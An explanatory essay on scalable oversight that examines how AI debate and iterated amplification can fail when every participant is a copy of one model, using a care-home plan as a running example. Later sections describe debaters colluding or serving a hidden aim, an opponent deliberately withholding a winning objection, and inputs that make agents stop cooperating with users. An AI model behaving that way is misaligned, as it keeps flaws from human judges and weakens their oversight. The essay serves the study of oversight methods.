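# Shared blind spots in AI debate and iterated amplification when every participant is a copy of one model

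## How debate and amplification are meant to bring flaws to the judge

Debate and iterated amplification are proposed methods for supervising AI systems on tasks whose results a person cannot check unaided. In debate, two models argue over an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and each gains by exposing flaws in the other's case. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to several instances of a model, and combines the replies into a better answer than one instance would have produced alone. Researchers at OpenAI published papers on both methods in 2018. Both were proposed in the hope that if an answer has a serious flaw, some participant will raise it in terms the judge can follow.

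### Why supervisors need help

Developers train present-day models partly on human ratings. A person scores an output or picks the better of two, and training shifts the model towards outputs that people rate highly. This works as long as the rater can tell good outputs from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much of the job a person can do. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. There are others they cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot doing a backflip. On harder questions, the rater can study a finished answer and still not know whether it is right, because any flaw is too subtle to find without help.

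A person rating code may already be unable to tell from reading a program whether it will run. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses this case to introduce "scalable oversight", the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it. Economic policy is even harder to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that waiting several years to see a policy's results is far too slow for training. Developers then tend to train on something they can measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, in place of long-term benefit to society. A model trained hard enough on reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

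Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem, because the rater may be no better at checking the explanation than at checking the answer. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make this point about systems that exceed human ability in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, so they bring in a second strong system to scrutinise the first. Outside help also has limits. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments with four oversight games, including debate, in which the overseer succeeded less often in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate did best of the four at a given gap in strength between overseer and system.

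### One debate

Under Irving and colleagues' rules, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner based on an instruction such as "pick the debater who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so neither benefits from letting the other's mistake pass. Training repeats this many times and reinforces the behavior that led to wins.

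"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The debater for Alaska objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the debater for Bali replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never has to collect everything that bears on the choice. The full case for each place is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single branch of it. If both debaters are strong and each looks for the most damaging reply at every turn, the outcome of that branch is evidence about the whole tree.

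The same narrowing works on technical questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debater that submits a large software change and an opponent that reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the submitter traces through the function to defend it. The reviewer then attacks a single step, a call to an outside library. The submitter cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. A person can look that up in a minute without understanding the rest of the code. A question small enough for a human to answer directly is called a base question.

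All of this depends on a claim central to Irving and colleagues' proposal, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They have a mathematical result for idealised debaters, but they treat the claim as something to test, and they ran one small experiment. They trained an image classifier to name a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, then let an honest player and a lying player take turns choosing which pixels it saw. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% of the time when the two players chose, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. The gain is large, but the question had a clear right answer and the players were search programs with full access to the judge.

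The judge is a human, whose preferences are the only source of the reward. Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates, so that people need not judge them all. After training, the debating model can answer questions without a debate.

In the original rules by Irving and colleagues, each debater chooses which answer to argue for, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Later experiments often assign opposing answers instead. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for instance, both debaters read a text and argue for different answers to a question about it, while the judge sees only the debate transcript. Assigning sides ensures that the debaters disagree about the answer, but it doesn't determine which considerations they raise.

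### One round of amplification

Amplification uses a human expert and a model, with no opponents. Christiano and colleagues give the expert a question too large to answer alone. The expert asks instances of the model sub-questions one at a time, reading each reply before asking the next, and after a set number of them writes an answer to the original question. Each instance that handles a sub-question is called a subagent. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes this step more simply as a human answering a question with access to a model.

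The second half of the round is distillation. The developer trains the model to give, in a single step, the answer that the expert and the subagents reached together. Copies of the improved model then serve as the subagents in the next round. At first the model answers at random and the expert does all the work. The model learns to copy the simple answers that the expert can give unaided. The expert can then use the model's help to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers too. If all goes well, the result is a single model that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the expert and no longer needs to split the question up.

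Christiano and colleagues illustrate this process with the choice between two designs for a city's public transport. The expert asks which design is more useful, which costs more, and what risks or problems each might have. Each question can be split further. The question of usefulness, for example, includes which groups of passengers each design serves badly. Combining the answers takes more than facts, because someone must decide how to compare benefits and which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme has no measure of a good answer beyond how the human combines the parts, and they hope that the model will learn the human's value judgements along with the skill.

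The human is also meant to do less of the work. Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate how the expert chooses sub-questions and combines the replies, and use it to generate most of the training data. They add that once the main model is capable enough, it might even take over finding useful sub-questions. In their experiments, the method learned five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers did. But these results give little evidence of how well the human's work could be handed over, because a hand-written procedure stood in for the human throughout and none of the tasks called for a value judgement.

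### Why the participants are usually copies

Here, copies are instances of a model that have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Copies can have different prompts, roles and random seeds, so two debaters can argue opposite sides in different tones and still be copies.

The main reason for using copies in debate is fairness. If one debater is much stronger than the other, it may be able to tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute, and running both from the same weights removes that gap. Using copies also allows self-play, the method by which chess and Go programs improved. As one side gets better, the other has to improve to keep up. Geoffrey Irving made this comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, which describes the basic idea as posing a question to two similar copies of a strong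 model. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* defines a judge's accuracy by its verdicts on debates between two identical copies of a debater. In theoretical work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one debater by repeatedly playing the other against itself, which keeps the computing effort of the two sides comparable.

Amplification uses copies by design, since there is only one model to call on. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage over a human team, because the copies have no rivalries or conflicting preferences to manage. Cost also favors copies in both schemes, since training one strong model is cheaper than training several. And if a developer's best model is well ahead of its others, the only equally strong opponent the developer can give it is a copy of itself.

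### When every participant misses the same thing

Models can be wrong about facts, such as how many falls a bed rail prevents. They can also make value errors, which are wrong views of what matters or how much it matters, such as treating falls as the only thing worth counting. A shared blind spot is a kind of flaw that every participant fails to raise for the same reason. Value errors can produce shared blind spots because a model's view of what matters influences which objections it comes up with.

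Adding participants is a good defence against random lapses. If a reader overlooks a certain flaw one time in five, two readers whose lapses are independent will both overlook it one time in 25, and three readers one time in 125. But if something in the weights makes the model overlook that kind of flaw every time, every copy will miss it, and taking a vote among them won't help. AISI's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes the same distinction for human judges: a procedure can overcome random errors by taking enough samples, but if the judge is systematically wrong, it has to ask different questions.

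Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, show how easily the two kinds of error get confused. They imagine an AI system that writes ten research papers, each giving some evidence that its successor is not pursuing a hidden goal. If the papers are read as ten independent findings, the danger looks small. But if all ten rely on one mistaken assumption about how such models work, the danger is much greater than it looks, even though no single paper overstates its result. Bowkis and colleagues list shared weights, training data and pressures from the training process among the sources of such hidden connections. None of this requires any intent to deceive, because a copy with a blind spot does not notice the flaw it fails to show the judge.

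Errors about values are also harder to catch at the last step of a debate. The dispute over the software library ended with a claim that a person could look up, but no document records how much a resident's wish to sleep late should count against a lower risk of falling. This may be why Buhl and colleagues limit their safety argument for a debate-trained system to technical research questions and explicitly exclude questions that involve value judgements. They say they expect less systematic human bias in the domain they chose.

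### A care-home plan

Suppose a company that runs care homes asks a model to assess a plan. Under the plan, staff would wake all residents at seven, serve one menu at fixed hours, keep the garden door locked except during supervised walks, and decide each day's activities. The plan would reduce falls and cut the wage bill. Suppose also that the model has a value error: it gives too little weight to people's freedom to choose.

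Residents care about the choices that the plan removes. *Wishes and Needs of Nursing Home Residents* reviews 41 studies, more than half of which found that residents considered it essential to do things for themselves and to have a say, down to when they get up, what they wear and what they eat. In *Care Home Life and Identity*, one resident asked to sleep in and allegedly got no breakfast, because breakfast time had passed and the staff were busy. *Self-worth systems in aging societies*, another review, warns that safety routines can keep a person alive while removing every meaningful decision from their life. An assessment that leaves this out has a serious flaw, which a director of the company would probably see at once if anyone brought it up.

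Two copies of the model debate the plan, with the director as judge. One argues for it. The other objects that the savings are overstated, because waking everybody at seven takes more staff than the plan provides. The first copy points to the rota. The second says that residents who walk less will grow weaker and fall more often, and the first points to the supervised walks. The debate narrows to whether the rota covers the early shift. The director checks that it does and approves the plan. The opponent has argued as hard as it could and the director has answered the base question correctly, but neither debater has mentioned the residents' choice. If the copies had been free to pick their own answers, both might have recommended the plan from the start.

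In amplification, the director asks three subagents about falls, costs, and any other problems with the plan. The third lists infection at shared meals, staff turnover and the danger of a locked door in a fire, but does not mention choice. The director combines the replies into a favourable report, and distillation trains the next model to write such reports directly. The director might think to ask about choice, but amplification is meant for questions on which a human director cannot be expected to think of everything.

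The debate version of the example holds only if the value error affects the search for arguments as well as the weighing of them, so that neither copy comes up with choice as a point worth one of its few statements. A debater is rewarded for persuading the judge, whatever weight the model itself gives to a consideration. A copy with the value error might therefore still raise the loss of choice and win, if it could predict how strongly the director would react to it.

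The direction of the error is also an assumption, and probably the wrong one for current models. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) audited the advice that Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave on personal dilemmas, using another model, DeepSeek-V3, to score the replies. All three promoted personal autonomy at close to the top of the scale in every type of dilemma, and gave family obligation less weight than the audit's survey benchmark did. Copies with that leaning would probably argue for letting the resident sleep late. If asked whether an elderly man should move away from the daughter who visits him every day, they might all defend his right to decide and never mention how the move would affect her.

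## What debate's guarantees assume about the opposing debater

A guarantee for debate consists of completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a debater with a true answer can win whatever its opponent does. Soundness means that an honest opponent can defeat a false answer, however cleverly the other side argues for it. If the debate involves chance, each holds with a stated probability. Theorists have proved both for several versions of debate, showing that with a sound judge and optimal play, a person can settle questions far too large to work through alone. The proofs describe an honest strategy that wins, but they don't establish whether a given trained model will find it. Using copies of one model mainly puts soundness at risk, because the director can't reject the care-home plan for its real flaw unless a debater points that flaw out.

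### What the opponent must know in the original protocol

Irving and colleagues studied the power of debate by modeling the judge as a fast algorithm. If one model offers evidence and the judge checks it, they can settle questions whose answers have short proofs. Adding an opponent's reply extends this to claims of the form "there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge accepts". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes an extremely long time.

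Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. One debater, the proposer, states how many primes there are below a billion and how many of them are below half a billion. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too. The opponent says which, and the proposer splits that half again. After about thirty splits a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does little more than add and subtract, but the opponent must know at every step which count is wrong. Suppose both debaters are copies of a model that mistakes 91 (7 × 13) for a prime. The proposer's total is then one too high, but the opponent's own count agrees with it, so the opponent doesn't dispute it and the judge never checks 91, even though that would take only a few seconds.

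The phrase "for every reply y" covers every reply that anyone could make, including the reply that residents should decide when they get up. A trained opponent makes only the replies that its weights produce. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system can reach optimal play, but they hope that debaters close to it will still be honest, "sometimes missing arguments but not intentionally misleading the human". Two copies of one model, though, are likely to miss the same arguments. Their play may even look like an equilibrium, since neither copy loses by ignoring the residents' choice while the other ignores it too. It isn't one if the director cares about choice, because a debater that raised the point would win.

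### Checking one step of a long argument

The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption for the honest side. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only a moderate (polynomial) number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. Under suitable conditions, the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is. In return, the proposer has to write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time.

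In the simplest version, the proposer writes down every step, the opponent names one it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A version for fuzzier questions uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn that excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, the proposer estimates how likely a person is to see such a flaw, say three in four. If the opponent disagrees with an estimate, it stops the debate and human raters look at that study. The proposer wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw, and the opponent wins otherwise.

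The opponent therefore has to predict what people would say. Both debaters do this from what they learned in training, and only the judge consults real people. The proofs assume that the predictions are very accurate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate the models, and leave open whether debaters with roughly correct predictions would be enough. When the debaters are copies, they are likely to make the same prediction errors. If both expect three in four raters to fault a study when only one in four would, the opponent has no reason to stop the debate, and the raters never see the study.

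A gap in the plan does as much damage, because the guarantee covers only whether the proposer carried out the plan correctly. If the plan never asks whether caffeine made the students sleep worse, even a flawless review will leave sleep out. In another version, the proposer also writes the plan and justifies each step, so an opponent could attack the omission, but only if it notices. After training, the debate runs without human feedback, and the user trusts the answer as long as the opponent points out no flaw. The user therefore can't tell whether a silent opponent has checked everything or has a blind spot.

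*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate the judge needs to read. It defines a question's debate query complexity as the minimum number of bits the judge must read. For a computation made of about a million elementary logic steps, 23 bits are enough. The proposer writes down the result of every step, and the opponent gives the 20-bit address of a wrong one. The judge reads the address, the result at that step and its two inputs, so 20 of the 23 bits are the opponent's choice of where to look. The proof assumes all-powerful debaters, so the opponent always finds a wrong step if there is one. A weaker opponent might miss it, and a judge who reads so little would then have almost no chance of finding it.

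### Flaws nobody can locate and flaws nobody suspects

An honest debater can also lose when it knows that the opposing argument contains an error but can't find it. Suppose a proposer claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. The proposer divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so one of the ten claims must be false. But finding the factor could take any computer impractically long. The opponent has to guess which range contains it, and will probably guess wrong and lose. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it appeared unprompted in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

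Obfuscated arguments and shared blind spots can both keep the judge from seeing the decisive flaw. In the prime example, though, the opponent has good reason to doubt the argument and could say so, while two copies that both overlook the residents' choice have no such reason. Enough computing power would also find the factor, but the same model searching for longer may only find more objections about falls, costs and rotas.

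Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to counter obfuscation, lets the opponent win by expressing doubt. The proposer, here called the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The opponent, here called the estimator, states how probable each one is, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim to pursue, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and is rewarded in proportion to the error it exposes. In the prime example, the estimator gives each range a one-in-ten chance of containing the factor. Whichever range the prover picks, the estimate is probably off by only 0.1, or by only 0.01 if the prover repeats the trick inside that range, so the false argument earns the prover almost nothing.

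### When the estimator shares the prover's error

The outcome is different if the estimator believes the false subclaim. Suppose the prover argues that the care-home plan is acceptable because four subclaims all hold: falls will drop, the savings are real, the rota covers the early shift, and it is all right to wake everyone at seven. The director would reject the last one if asked. The estimator is a copy with the same value error, so it gives the plan a probability of 0.9 and each subclaim 0.97.

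The protocol has a stability parameter, ρ, which limits how strongly the overall answer may depend on small errors in the subclaims. For four subclaims that must all hold, ρ is 4. With one level of subclaims, the prover's reward is then up to 1/16 when its opening answer agrees with the estimator's, and up to 1 for exposing a wrong estimate in front of the human. This prover finds nothing wrong with the estimates, so it disputes none of them and receives 0.9/16 on average, or about 0.056. If the estimator had given the plan a probability of 0.05, the prover would have received about 0.003, so the shared error makes the reward for a bad answer eighteen times as large as it should be.

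The prover could have gained 0.97, far more than it earned, by picking the claim about the waking time, calling the estimate too high and letting the director decide, even though this would have defeated its own answer. But because it shares the estimator's error, it doesn't know that this reward is available. The director judges only the subclaim that the prover picks, and the prover might well pick the one about the rota.

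This doesn't contradict the soundness theorem, which guarantees that for every prover there is some estimator that limits the prover's reward for false answers. The proof constructs that estimator by adjusting its probabilities until the prover can't tell them, on average, from the true answers. The construction consults the prover's strategy many times, and its complexity includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 4,096 for four. Such an estimator could reflect that the director turns down half the plans the prover endorses, and give them low probabilities without identifying the reason.

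A plain copy of the prover starts with the prover's opinions, but it would gain by trying lower estimates. If it put the waking-time claim at 0.3 and the prover called that too low, the prover would lose 0.3 when the director answered. Whether training leads the copy to try lower estimates is an empirical question.

### Picking subclaims at random

An opponent can challenge an argument without having opinions about its subclaims. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the opponent draws a subclaim at random, with probabilities computed from the structure of the argument. Suppose a claim counts as true if most studies in a field support it, and the proposer says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, the proposer must have misreported at least a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those it lists as supportive. A study drawn at random from that list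 therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of being misreported. If the proposer says that 50 out of 99 studies support the claim, a single false report could change the result and would be hard to find. The opponent may then object that the argument is too sensitive, and the proposer loses.

ρ also sets the limit on sensitivity in this protocol. If the argument has d levels of subclaims, the opponent catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each debate. The same rule for drawing subclaims works against every proposer, whereas the estimator in the earlier proof has to fit one particular prover.

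For the care-home plan with its four subclaims, a random draw picks the waking time one time in four, and ten independent debates pick it at least once with a probability of 94%. The director then answers the question directly, so it doesn't matter that both copies think the early start is harmless. None of the other protocols protects as well against an error that both debaters share. But this protection works only if the waking time is on the list. Li and colleagues require that correct answers to the subclaims settle the original question, and that people can easily verify this for any list the proposer offers. If the proposer lists true claims about falls, savings, the rota and fire safety, every draw will confirm the plan. The director would have to notice the omission without the help that debate was supposed to provide.

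### Four reasons why nobody names the flaw

Whether debate can bring out a missing objection depends on why it is missing. One possible reason is that neither debater can conceive of it. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, models this geometrically. Each debater can represent certain directions in a space of possible outputs, and debate pools the directions of both. The gain over the better debater alone is √(K² + η²) − K, where K is the better debater's score on its own and η measures what the other adds. For copies of one model, η is zero, so the gain is zero. Young assumes that the score is a linear function of the representation, and treats debate as a way to find better outputs, without a judge who might misread them. The result therefore supports only the conclusion that a second copy brings no new ideas. The second copy could still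 help a judge check the first one's ideas.

Other debaters detect the flaw but give it no weight. A model may have read dozens of studies in which care-home residents ask for a say in how they spend their day, and still treat that request as trivial when it recommends a plan.

It is also possible that both debaters know of the flaw and keep quiet because they want the same outcome. The zero-sum rule is meant to prevent this. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but warned that the two could then collude on lies that sound consistent. However, a zero-sum reward stops collusion only between debaters that care about nothing else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, model a debater that maximises its success in the debate plus some multiple of a hidden aim. They show that it can often serve the hidden aim with little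 loss of success in the debate, because it can choose among many sets of true statements that win equally well. For example, an opponent that wants residents woken at seven could defeat a first draft of the plan by pointing out a gap in the rota. The company would then close the gap and leave the waking time unchanged.

Finally, a debater may point out the flaw to a judge who doesn't recognise it as one. Even an opponent that finds every flaw can lose when people answer base questions wrongly. Irving and colleagues worried that people would keep a false belief whatever the opponent said. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another, and that judges who relied on physical evidence tended to do better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites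 a result by Voudouris and colleagues that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, though a diverse jury may reduce the risk.

### The main defence: predicting what the judge will mind

A good reply to the worry about shared value errors is that the opponent only needs to predict the judge's reaction correctly, because its reward depends on the verdict alone. How the judge will react is a factual question about people, so a model that gives no weight to freedom of choice can still know that most directors would be uncomfortable about a ninety-year-old woman going without breakfast because she slept in. If mentioning her would win the debate, a debater trained to win has a strong reason to do so.

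The proposer can predict this objection too, so it will either change the plan before the debate or prepare to defend it. The final answer may then respect the residents' choice even though neither debater values it. Doubly-efficient debate already works this way, since both debaters predict what a person would say instead of giving their own views. If this argument holds, copies with a value error that know the judge's values well enough are no more dangerous in a debate than copies that share those values.

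The care-home example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose the opponent gets +1 if the director rejects the plan and −1 if the director approves it, and can raise only one objection. If it disputes the rota, the director has a 30% chance of rejecting the plan, so the expected reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If it raises the residents' choice instead, and the director cares about that, the chance of rejection is 90% and the expected reward is +0.8. The numbers are invented, and each row of the table shows the rewards as the opponent would estimate them.

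| The opponent's situation | Dispute the rota | Raise the residents' choice | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't conceive of the objection | −0.4 | not an option | disputes the rota |
| It doesn't care about choice but knows that the director does | −0.4 | +0.8 | raises choice |
| It doesn't care about choice and assumes that the director doesn't either | −0.4 | −0.8 | disputes the rota |
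| It wants the plan to go ahead, and values this at 3 | +1.7 | +1.1 | disputes the rota |
| The director wouldn't see the loss of choice as a flaw, and it knows this | −0.4 | −0.8 | disputes the rota |

The defence works only in the second row, where debaters know of a flaw and don't care about it, and only if they predict the judge correctly. This may still be the most common situation with present models. Research on care homes has often documented residents' wish for a say, so a model trained on a wide range of text has probably learned that people mind losing it. Similarly, in the case of the elderly man and his daughter, a model that gives family obligation little weight in its advice can probably still predict that a judge would want to hear about the daughter's visits.

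However, a model can know something and still not think of it when it matters. It may agree that choice matters as soon as someone mentions it, but never think of it while looking for objections. During the debate, such a model is no better off than one that can't conceive of the flaw. Training might teach it to look further, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

A wrong prediction about the director has a similar effect. Two copies will probably make the same wrong prediction. If both predict that a winning objection would fail, the opponent doesn't raise it and the proposer doesn't prepare for it. Raising it once would show the opponent that it wins, but the opponent predicts that it would lose by doing so.

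The plan goes ahead exactly when the opponent loses, so the opponent gains by deliberately withholding a winning objection only if it values the plan at more than 2, the difference in score between winning and losing. A mild preference for the plan isn't enough. But if another objection would win just as surely, the opponent can withhold the first without hurting its chance of winning, as in the case of the gap in the rota.

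If the director wouldn't see the problem, an opponent that is better at predicting the director's judgement is less likely to raise it. The same can happen when a model stands in for the human judge, as Irving and colleagues suggest for most training debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that such stand-ins learn human judgements from a limited number of samples and are likely to be flawed. If the developer builds the stand-in from the same weights as the debaters, it may undervalue choice too, and the debaters will then learn that the objection doesn't win.

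Experiments have begun to show what makes an opponent useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compares debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single model, on code and logic tasks whose answers a program can verify. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check, and the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, debate had no effect, and the judges verified much less when a critic took part. A strong model can easily have that advantage over the judge on code. On the care-home plan, the director is already the better judge of whether the loss of choice is acceptable, so a critic can help by bringing up that loss.

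## What amplification does with an error that every copy makes

Amplification, unlike debate, doesn't reward any participant for pointing out what another has missed. If all the copies overlook a flaw, it is caught only if the human asks about it or the method of combining the copies' work compensates for the error. Two years before the 2018 amplification paper, its first author, Paul Christiano, proposed two such methods, one that uses voting and one that breaks questions into very simple pieces.

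### One omission, round by round

The director asked three questions about the care-home plan, and none was about the residents' freedom to choose. Even a direct question might not have helped. If the director asks whether it matters that residents can't decide when to get up, a copy with the value error may reply that people soon get used to a routine. The director then appears to have checked the issue, and gives it little space in the report that the next model learns from.

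In the original scheme, the model starts by answering at random, so a shared error would have to come from the human's habits or from faulty learning. A developer today would more likely start with a model already trained on a large amount of text, and its biases would affect the first round.

Amplification can sometimes repair such an omission. Suppose the director thinks of residents' choice in one assessment out of five, and the copies initially never raise it. After the first round, a fifth of the reports cover it. Suppose also that each distilled model mentions it as often as the previous round's reports did, and that the director keeps the point whenever a copy raises it. A second-round report then omits it only when both the director and the copy miss it, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. After ten rounds, 89% of the reports would cover it.

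But if the developer has the model always write its most likely report, the model leaves choice out every time, because four reports in five leave it out. The next round then gains nothing from the last. The director's own occasional question about choice can disappear in the same way once a second model chooses the sub-questions, as Christiano and colleagues planned for most of the training data. And if the director never thinks of choice at all, the rounds have nothing to build on.

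### Voting among three agents

Christiano's first proposal deals with agents that fail occasionally. Combining many of them makes failure more likely if any one of them can ruin the answer. If a task needs ten agents and each fails 1% of the time, the group fails 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If a model distilled from that group then fills all ten places in the next round, the failure rate rises to 63%, and one round later failure is almost certain.

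He called his remedy reliability amplification. Three agents discuss the question, each proposes an action, and each then votes for as many of the three proposals as it likes. The system picks at random among those with the most votes. If two sound agents can always recognise each other's proposals, the group fails only when at least two of the three agents are bad. If each agent independently fails 1% of the time, the probability of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Ten such groups working on one task would fail about 0.3% of the time, which is less than the original 1% for a single agent, so the error shrinks from round to round. By the same arithmetic, it would grow if each agent initially failed more than about 3.5% of the time.

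The 0.03% failure rate is a best case. Exactly one of the three agents is bad about 3% of the time. If the other two can't tell its proposal from their own, they pick it a third of the time, which brings the failure rate back to 1%. If they pick it only one time in ten, the rate is about 0.3%.

Christiano therefore requires that the sound agents be able to settle on one answer when a question has many good ones. In his example, each agent draws at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with different good answers can't agree that all of them are good, no vote can bring the error below 1%. For a task with many steps, the agents also need a common plan that the others can continue if the agent that proposed it fails.

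The other condition is that the participants have similar abilities. If a malicious superintelligence replaced one of three friendly humans, it would probably dominate the discussion, even if such replacements were rare. Even when both conditions hold, discussion leaves each agent less time to work on its own answer, so the group becomes more reliable but less capable. Christiano hoped to recover the lost capability by alternating this step with ordinary amplification.

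Copies of one model seem well suited to both conditions, since they tend to agree and none is much cleverer than the rest. But Christiano's definition of failure excludes questions that all the agents fail on. He assumes a small probability that the agent drawn is bad, whatever the question, and requires the sound agents to behave well on every input. When a reader objected that three identical agents can't be usefully combined, Christiano agreed.

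On a question where each copy fails 90% of the time, a majority of three copies fails with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³, or 97.2%. Voting reduces failures when each copy fails less than 50% of the time and increases them when each fails more often than that. Such questions may not be visible in an average failure rate. Suppose a model fails 90% of the time on one question in a hundred and 0.1% of the time on all the others. It fails 1% of the time overall, so a developer who treats the failures as independent would expect a vote of three to reduce this to 0.03%. The actual rate would be 0.97%, because nearly all the failures come from questions on which voting increases failures. In general, how much a group gains from voting depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated.

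Voting is also a poor way to deal with omissions. If each copy has a one-in-ten chance of listing residents' choice as a problem, independently of the others, then at least one of three lists will include it 27% of the time, but a majority will include it only 2.8% of the time. A director who reads all three lists is therefore more likely to see the problem than one who keeps only the points that most of them include. But if the model never lists the problem, pooling more lists doesn't help either.

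### Breaking questions into harmless pieces

Christiano's second proposal, security amplification, is meant for failures that affect every copy at once. He was mainly concerned with what he calls attacks, which are inputs that make an agent stop cooperating with its user, such as a clever argument for sabotaging a project. An argument that persuades one copy will persuade ten, so a vote among them is useless. He proposes splitting questions until each piece is too simple to contain an attack.

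In one of his examples, an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If the system gives some agents one word each, and gives others only descriptions of how the words fit together, perhaps no agent ever reads the whole phrase. The group can then process a sentence that would have made any one agent fail, even if nobody knows which phrase causes the failure.

To say when a piece is simple enough, Christiano imagines somebody making up questions at random. Half the time, this person makes up a question and then picks one of the sub-questions that would come up in answering it. If μ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, then the complexity of Q is

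k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in a million tries has a complexity of about 20, and one that comes up once in a hundred million tries has a complexity of about 27. Sub-questions tend to be less complex than the questions they come from, because many different questions can lead to the same sub-question. For example, "When did this happen?" comes up when somebody asks whether an event helped cause the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If every question has 16 sub-questions, a sub-question is simpler than its parent as long as the parent accounts for less than 1/32 of the total probability of all the questions that could lead to the sub-question.

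The scheme is safe if the simplest attack is more complex than the pieces left when splitting stops. Christiano estimated that ten people could write two million test questions a year. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful human, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He also said his formula could not be the right definition, and later added that his particular procedure for splitting questions can't work on its own.

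The method assumes that failures need an unusual trigger, but a value error doesn't need one. A model that undervalues freedom of choice fails on questions as simple as any the scheme would produce, such as "Is it all right to wake everyone at seven?" Somebody making up questions about care homes would probably reach that one early. Christiano concedes that his method probably couldn't help if the trigger were common, for example if an agent failed whenever it read the phrase "one more".

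Splitting might still help in some cases, because it can separate facts from judgements. The director could ask how many residents now get up after eight, how often they complain about fixed mealtimes, and what research has found about people who lose control over their day. A copy with the value error may answer all of these correctly. The director then decides how much the answers matter, without relying on the model's judgement. This works as long as a person combines the answers, but when a model imitates that person, the model makes the judgement again.

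None of this helps if the error lies in the choice of sub-questions. If no copy asks about the residents' choice, there is no piece to simplify. Finer splitting may make the omission more likely. A copy that reads the whole plan might think of a woman who has slept until nine all her life, but a copy that only has to say whether the rota covers the early shift has no reason to think of her. Christiano also states that security amplification followed by distillation removes weaknesses that came from the human but leaves those that the learning process introduced. A value error that the model picked up in its earlier training is one of the weaknesses that remain.

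### Can good parts make a bad whole?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out his objections to amplification in 2018, and Christiano answered them point by point. Yudkowsky began by observing that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. If many kind people were trained to each carry out one step of a computation that none of them understood, their kindness would not affect the result. Subagents that each see a tiny fragment of a question are in a similar position. Each might care about the residents, but none would know that its calculation about shift lengths determines when the residents get up.

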